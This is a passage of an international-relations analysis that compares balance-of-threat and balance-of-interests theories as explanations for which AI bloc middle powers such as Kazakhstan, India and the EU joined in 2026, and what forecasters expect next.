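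Sweeney and Fritz (2004), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, proposed that interests explain great-power alliances. Gibler and Rider (2004), in *Prior Commitments*, tested the role of interests with data on pairs of states, adding shared interests to an older model in which states enter alliances to trade security for freedom of action. Similar interests, together with the concentration of capabilities, predicted which alliances formed. This result fits Schweller's view that states choose partners with compatible goals, but it does not test his formula, because two satisfied states can have as much in common as two ambitious ones.

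Studies that compare balancing with bandwagoning disagree, largely because they examine different decisions. Ruggiero used data on international disputes from 1816 to 2014 and found that countries joining a conflict tend to bandwagon. Motin, in a book on how states in Asia and Europe respond to China and Russia, found that bandwagoning has recently been rare there. Motin studied states facing a threatening great power, much as Walt did, while Ruggiero's data include states that could have stayed out. Schweller's criticism of Walt would lead us to expect this contrast.

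Using data on wars, lesser military disputes and sanctions, *Correlates of political alignment* (Rudkevich, 2014) found that leaders tend to return past support and rarely change sides from one conflict to the next. Where this holds, a country's record of favours given and received may predict its choice of AI bloc better than its present fears or ambitions.

### Who is revisionist in AI?

Schweller's revisionist states will use military force to get what they want. A status-quo state may also want more, but not enough to fight for it. By this standard, a middle power that wants more computing capacity is not revisionist. *Gain-seeking* is a better term for a country that would give up more to expand its AI capacity than to protect what it has. Schweller's formula can still help if the sacrifices it weighs are money, political independence and access to the other supplier.

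The change from land to computing power also affects which side an ambitious state should prefer. A power that gave an ally some of its own territory lost that territory, so states that wanted land usually had to follow a challenger. But the United States can let its companies sell chips abroad and still keep its lead, at least up to a point. A gain-seeking country may therefore get the most from the power most satisfied with the present order.

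It is not obvious which superpower is satisfied with the current order and which is dissatisfied. The United States leads in advanced chips and private investment, and it uses export controls to protect that lead. China has founded a new organisation to promote its own approach to governing AI, as a dissatisfied power would. In critical minerals the positions are reversed, because China benefits from existing supply chains and the US-led Pax Silica aims to change them.

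The United States is best treated as the status-quo power in chips and leading models, and China as the status-quo power in minerals such as gallium. Giving each superpower a single label would hide the fact that a mineral exporter that wants its own refineries may see the American side as the force for change, while a country that wants a say in AI standards may see China that way.

Even where the United States dominates, other states may have little desire to unite against it. *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, an article in *International Security*, argues that states balance against strong land powers but usually not against a leading sea power that seeks markets. This would help explain why no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War. The comparison only partly applies to AI, because a supplier that can shut off a government's systems has more power over that government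 than an ordinary trading partner does.

### Chips, or belief in a winner

A country that joins a bloc for chips, data centres or a place in a supply chain is bandwagoning for profit. The closest type is jackal bandwagoning, in which the follower offers support in return for a reward, although here the reward doesn't require taking territory from anyone. Piling on fits a country that rushes to join before a bloc stops admitting members, as Turkey did when it joined the Allies in 1945. Such a country may expect gains from membership or fear exclusion.

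Wave-of-the-future bandwagoning fits a government that thinks American or Chinese AI will win and wants to join that side early. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi suggests that a state growing stronger first attracts allies, then alarms others into balancing, and finally becomes so strong that they have no choice but to bandwagon. A government that expected one country to gain an unbeatable lead in AI might skip the balancing stage. Domino bandwagoning is more likely among neighbours that share power grids, data networks or technical standards, because one country's choice makes the same choice easier for the next.

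The timing of a decision can help distinguish these motives. A country that joins a bloc for chips should do so when it receives a firm offer, and lose interest if the chips are not delivered. A country that joins because it expects the bloc to win should do so after a striking technical success, even without an offer.

### A rule to set beside Walt's

To forecast a country's choice of bloc with balance of interests, an analyst first establishes what the country has in AI and what it wants. Budgets, industrial plans and earlier negotiations are better evidence than speeches, and they must predate the choice. The analyst then asks which bloc can supply what the country wants, and what the country would lose by joining that bloc.

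| What the middle power values | What balance of interests predicts |
|---|---|
| It mainly wants to keep what it has, and one bloc protects this better | It joins that bloc, even if it is the stronger one |
| It would pay a high price for more AI capacity, and one bloc offers much more of it | It joins that bloc, even if neither power threatens it |
| It would pay a high price for more, and each bloc offers something different | It joins both until one makes it choose, then keeps the more valuable offer |
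| It would pay little either to gain or to defend | It stays out, or follows its neighbours or the apparent winner |

The two theories differ most clearly when a country's main AI supplier gives it an ultimatum to commit exclusively. If neither power threatens the country with force and it has workable alternatives, Walt expects it to resist and reduce its dependence on the supplier. Schweller's theory predicts that it will comply if the supplier's offer is worth more than everything it would give up, including its freedom to deal with the other side. If a gain-seeking country refuses a clearly better offer when neither power has given it cause for fear, that is evidence against Schweller's theory.

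## Which states joined which bloc, and what the theories predicted

By December 2026, enough governments had chosen an AI bloc for their choices to be compared with the predictions of Walt's and Schweller's theories. Both theories should also be compared with a simpler rule, that existing allies of the United States join the American bloc and other states stay out of it. If that rule predicts the choices as well as the theories do, studying states' fears and ambitions adds little to a forecast.

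The table applies all three theories to five countries and the European Union. These predictions came after the choices, so a match is weaker evidence for a theory than a correct advance prediction would be.

| Case | Walt | Schweller | Alliance rule | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Joins the US bloc, out of fear of China | Joins the US bloc, which protects what it has | Joins the US bloc | Founding signatory of Pax Silica |
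| European Union | Works with the US but develops alternatives | Joins the US bloc if that secures chips | Joins the US bloc, since 23 of 27 members are in NATO | Joined Pax Silica in June 2026, with reservations |
| India | Joins the US bloc, out of fear of China | Joins both while it can | Stays out of the US bloc | Joined Pax Silica only |
| Pakistan | Joins the bloc of China, its backer against India | Joins China's bloc unless the US offers more | Stays out of the US bloc | Founding member of WAICO |
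| Indonesia | No clear prediction | Joins both while it can | Stays out of the US bloc | Founding member of WAICO; wants to work with both |
| Kazakhstan | Avoids an exclusive commitment | Joins both until one makes it choose | Stays out of the US bloc | Joined both |

The alliance rule predicts four of the six states correctly and gets India and Kazakhstan wrong. It also cannot predict which of the other states will join China. Japan doesn't help us choose between the theories, because all three rules make the same prediction for it.

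### Europe's reservations and South Asia's rivals

The EU took three months to agree on joining. On 27 March 2026 France held up the European Commission's mandate to negotiate, fearing that Pax Silica would mainly serve American economic interests, as Paulic reported in *Semiconductors*. France denied that it was alone, saying that seven other member states also wanted more clarification, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026).

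The Commission won over member states with assurances described in Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. These were that the Pax Silica Declaration was not legally binding and left the EU free to regulate as it liked, and that the Commission would ask Washington to confirm European access to advanced chips without export restrictions. The Commission signed on 25 June, shortly after adopting a package of measures to strengthen Europe's own technology, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The United States had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two models that same month.

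The alliance rule predicts that the EU would join but does not explain its delay or its reservations. Walt's theory explains these better, since a customer worried about its supplier should avoid an exclusive commitment and build alternatives. Schweller's theory accounts for the EU's interest in chips. The Commission believed that a joint statement of August 2025 already guaranteed access to them, so it was protecting something it thought it had, as a status-quo power would.

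India was taking part in Pax Silica by early June, when the Commission listed it as a participant. Its absence from WAICO is more informative. When WAICO opened for signature in July, Washington had not yet announced any rule against belonging to both, and Kazakhstan joined both without difficulty. A country interested only in gain might have done the same, especially one that wants to speak for poorer countries on AI. India's long rivalry with China is a good explanation for why India stayed out, which favours Walt's theory. But India may also have expected little influence in an organisation based in Shanghai.

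Pakistan fears India more than it fears either superpower, so Walt's theory applies only indirectly. It predicts that Pakistan will side with the superpower that helps it against India. This prediction is correct, but it was easy to make. Schweller's theory explains the choice equally well if Pakistan had no comparable American offer, and there is no public evidence of one.

Indonesia has nickel and copper to bargain with. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said the country "should be able to be part of both", the Associated Press reported in October. This is the attitude Schweller's theory predicts for a gain-seeking state, although Indonesia has so far joined only one bloc.

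### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement on 16 July. The next day its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told a conference in Shanghai that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (Bitabar, 2026), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, explains the economic motive. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports. The government wants AI to make the rest of the economy more productive and to become an export industry, but the country cannot make the technology it needs.

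American suppliers provide most of Kazakhstan's computing power. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at the coal town of Ekibastuz. The minister expects 100,000 processors and $10 billion of investment. Kemelova (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan's Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water* that the first 304 megawatts are due in 2027. Power may be a problem, because Kazakhstan generated slightly less electricity than it used in 2025. The grid operator forecasts a surplus by 2029.

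Kazakhstan also worked with a Chinese company, 01.AI, to launch its national language model, AlemLLM. Local officials told the Associated Press that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. This figure is not comparable to Firebird's $10 billion, because the Chinese money covers the whole economy and has already arrived, while most of the American money is still only planned.

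Kazakhstan has also long followed a "multi-vector" foreign policy, seeking useful relations with competing powers instead of siding with one. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) adds that the country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American civilian reactor operators received. Washington therefore has something to lose by pushing Kazakhstan away.

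The State Department's draft letter put this policy under pressure in August. On 9 November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion piece by Allen Alekeyev, reported that the department had still not sent the letter. Kazakhstan had made no public comment and was still working with both sides. The Ekibastuz project had moved forward, with an initial agreement on 2 October to build a data centre there. Kazakhstan was not among the first ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, but neither were most members of Pax Silica. By early December, there was no public sign that Kazakhstan had left either bloc or that either had expelled it.

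Schweller's theory explains these choices most directly, because each bloc offered something the other did not. Walt's theory can explain why Kazakhstan avoids depending on one supplier, but the multi-vector policy long predates any fears over AI. If Washington enforces its condition, Schweller's theory predicts that Kazakhstan will keep the more valuable offer, probably the American one, since WAICO has little to match 100,000 advanced chips. Walt's theory predicts resistance only if Kazakhstan has workable alternatives, and it has few for computing power. But China is a neighbour, and offending it could harm Kazakhstan in ways unrelated to AI.

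### Is hedging a third choice?

"Everyone is hedging," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press. Hedging means keeping ties with both rivals so as not to depend on either. It differs from the seemingly similar distancing that Schweller expects of some weak states, because a state that distances itself avoids commitments. Kazakhstan made two in three weeks. Distancing would better describe a country that joined neither bloc.

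Walt's theory can explain some hedging as a precaution against a supplier, and Schweller's can explain some as a way to collect rewards from both blocs. Neither theory gives much weight to uncertainty, but a government may keep both options open simply because it cannot tell which power will become dangerous or whose technology will prove better.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) bases its argument on this uncertainty. It studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have real technical capacity and some freedom to choose their partners. Choosing a bloc means adopting its standards and rearranging supply chains, which is expensive to reverse. Tran therefore treats hedging as insurance, with a state accepting the drawbacks of delay to avoid locking itself into the wrong system.

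South Korea is the main example of delay. It is the world's second-largest chip producer and a US ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 and 2023, South Korea did not openly side with either country. It negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories, which gave the companies time to adjust. The United States could revoke the waivers, and in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might.

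This case supports Tran's argument only in part. South Korea hedged in its trade but not in its membership, since it helped to found Pax Silica in December 2025. A government protecting profitable factories would also have asked for waivers, even if it were certain about the future. South Korea's plan to develop its own AI models, supported by a 100-trillion-won growth fund, is better evidence that it was insuring itself, because it could probably use foreign models for less.

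Hedging is a distinct choice when a state gives something up to stay flexible, for example by turning down a clearly better exclusive offer when it fears neither power. Kazakhstan has not done this, because nobody has yet made it choose. Singapore may be a better test. It is a founding signatory of Pax Silica and attracts American AI investment, but it says it is considering joining WAICO. If it joins after Washington's warnings, it will be risking valuable ties to the United States to keep its options open.

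### Membership, use and research

A country that joins one bloc may still use AI from the other. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, told the Associated Press that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Japan relies on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to develop models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings. Saudi Arabia has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, but in September the Saudi company Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open model.

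Research partnerships also fit the blocs poorly. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. Countries that publish a lot have many joint papers with almost everyone, so the researchers compared each pair's number of joint papers with the number expected from the two countries' overall levels of collaboration. They called a tie significant if it averaged more than two standard deviations above that expectation from 2017 to 2021. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, including Pakistan.

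Trends in AI co-authorship would have misled a forecaster. India, Singapore and South Korea were moving closer to China in AI research and away from the United States, yet all three joined Pax Silica. Britain and Germany were moving towards the United States and away from China, while Japan, France and Italy were moving closer to both. The data end before either bloc existed, and scientists usually choose their own co-authors, so these ties probably reflect where good research is done more than what governments fear or want.

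### Have rewards moved anyone?

The United States mainly offers access to its companies, while China offers training, open models and public finance. The Associated Press reports that AidData, a research lab at William & Mary in Virginia, has found Chinese grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh are among the largest recipients.

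Even if all 37 founders of WAICO other than China received this money, at least 40 recipients did not become founding members. That fits Walt's finding that aid wins little loyalty. However, some of these countries may join later, and China may have wanted contracts or goodwill more than members.

Kazakhstan is the state most likely to have joined for the rewards. It signed the framework agreements with Firebird in the same month that it joined Pax Silica, which is the timing Schweller's theory would predict. But it was already buying American chips, and nobody has shown that the investment depended on membership. The prospect of secure chip supplies probably made it easier for the EU to join, but France's objections delayed the decision until the Commission promised to protect European autonomy.

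### What the forecasters expect

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks hedging will become harder. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted in Drezner's *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, Beckley argues that the superpowers paid well for allegiance during the Cold War, which let countries such as Egypt and India bargain for aid and arms. He argues that the United States and China now compete within one world economy and want control of the technology, finance and minerals that others depend on. In his view, middle powers cannot stand alone or form a power of their own, so they "must choose a larger system to lean into".

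Daniel Drezner, Beckley's colleague at Tufts, doubts that the superpowers will force other states to choose a bloc. Beckley himself accepts that India and a few other large countries may keep more freedom. More importantly, Drezner sees little sign that the Trump administration is trying to build the largest possible coalition against China, since it has put good economic relations with Beijing first. The State Department's draft letter, which became public after Drezner wrote this, shows that at least some American officials want an exclusive coalition, but the department's long delay in sending it fits his view.

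*Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, by Marks, disputes Beckley's argument, saying that the Gulf states have less reason to join the stronger patron when that patron has itself become a danger. President Trump, for example, threatened to bomb Oman. Marks thinks the Gulf states will probably build up their own industries, ports and AI infrastructure so that both superpowers need them, and does not expect them to turn to China for defence.

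Papageorgiou and colleagues applied Walt's theory directly to technology, but this exchange shares only some of its logic. Beckley expects exposed states to give way, as Walt expects of weak states without allies. Marks expects them to resist a threatening patron by strengthening themselves, which is closer to Walt's main prediction. Drezner's objection concerns what the superpowers want, which cannot be inferred from the middle powers' situation using either Walt's theory or Schweller's. Tran draws on network theory, although the idea of hedging to protect against coercion resembles Walt's reasoning.

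Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment study *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, start from technology instead of a theory of alignment. They vary how fast leading AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives, which gives four scenarios: "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World". In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the motive and the means to restrict access to the best systems. A middle power's best protection is then to control something the American AI industry needs. They find such leverage valuable in almost every scenario.

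The two alignment theories predict opposite responses to a large gap. A large gap makes access to American AI more valuable, so by Schweller's reasoning gain-seeking countries should accept stricter conditions to get it. It also makes a cutoff more damaging, so by Walt's reasoning the same countries should work harder on alternatives. If the gap is small, a country can turn down an exclusive American offer without losing much, and Beckley's forced choice becomes less likely.
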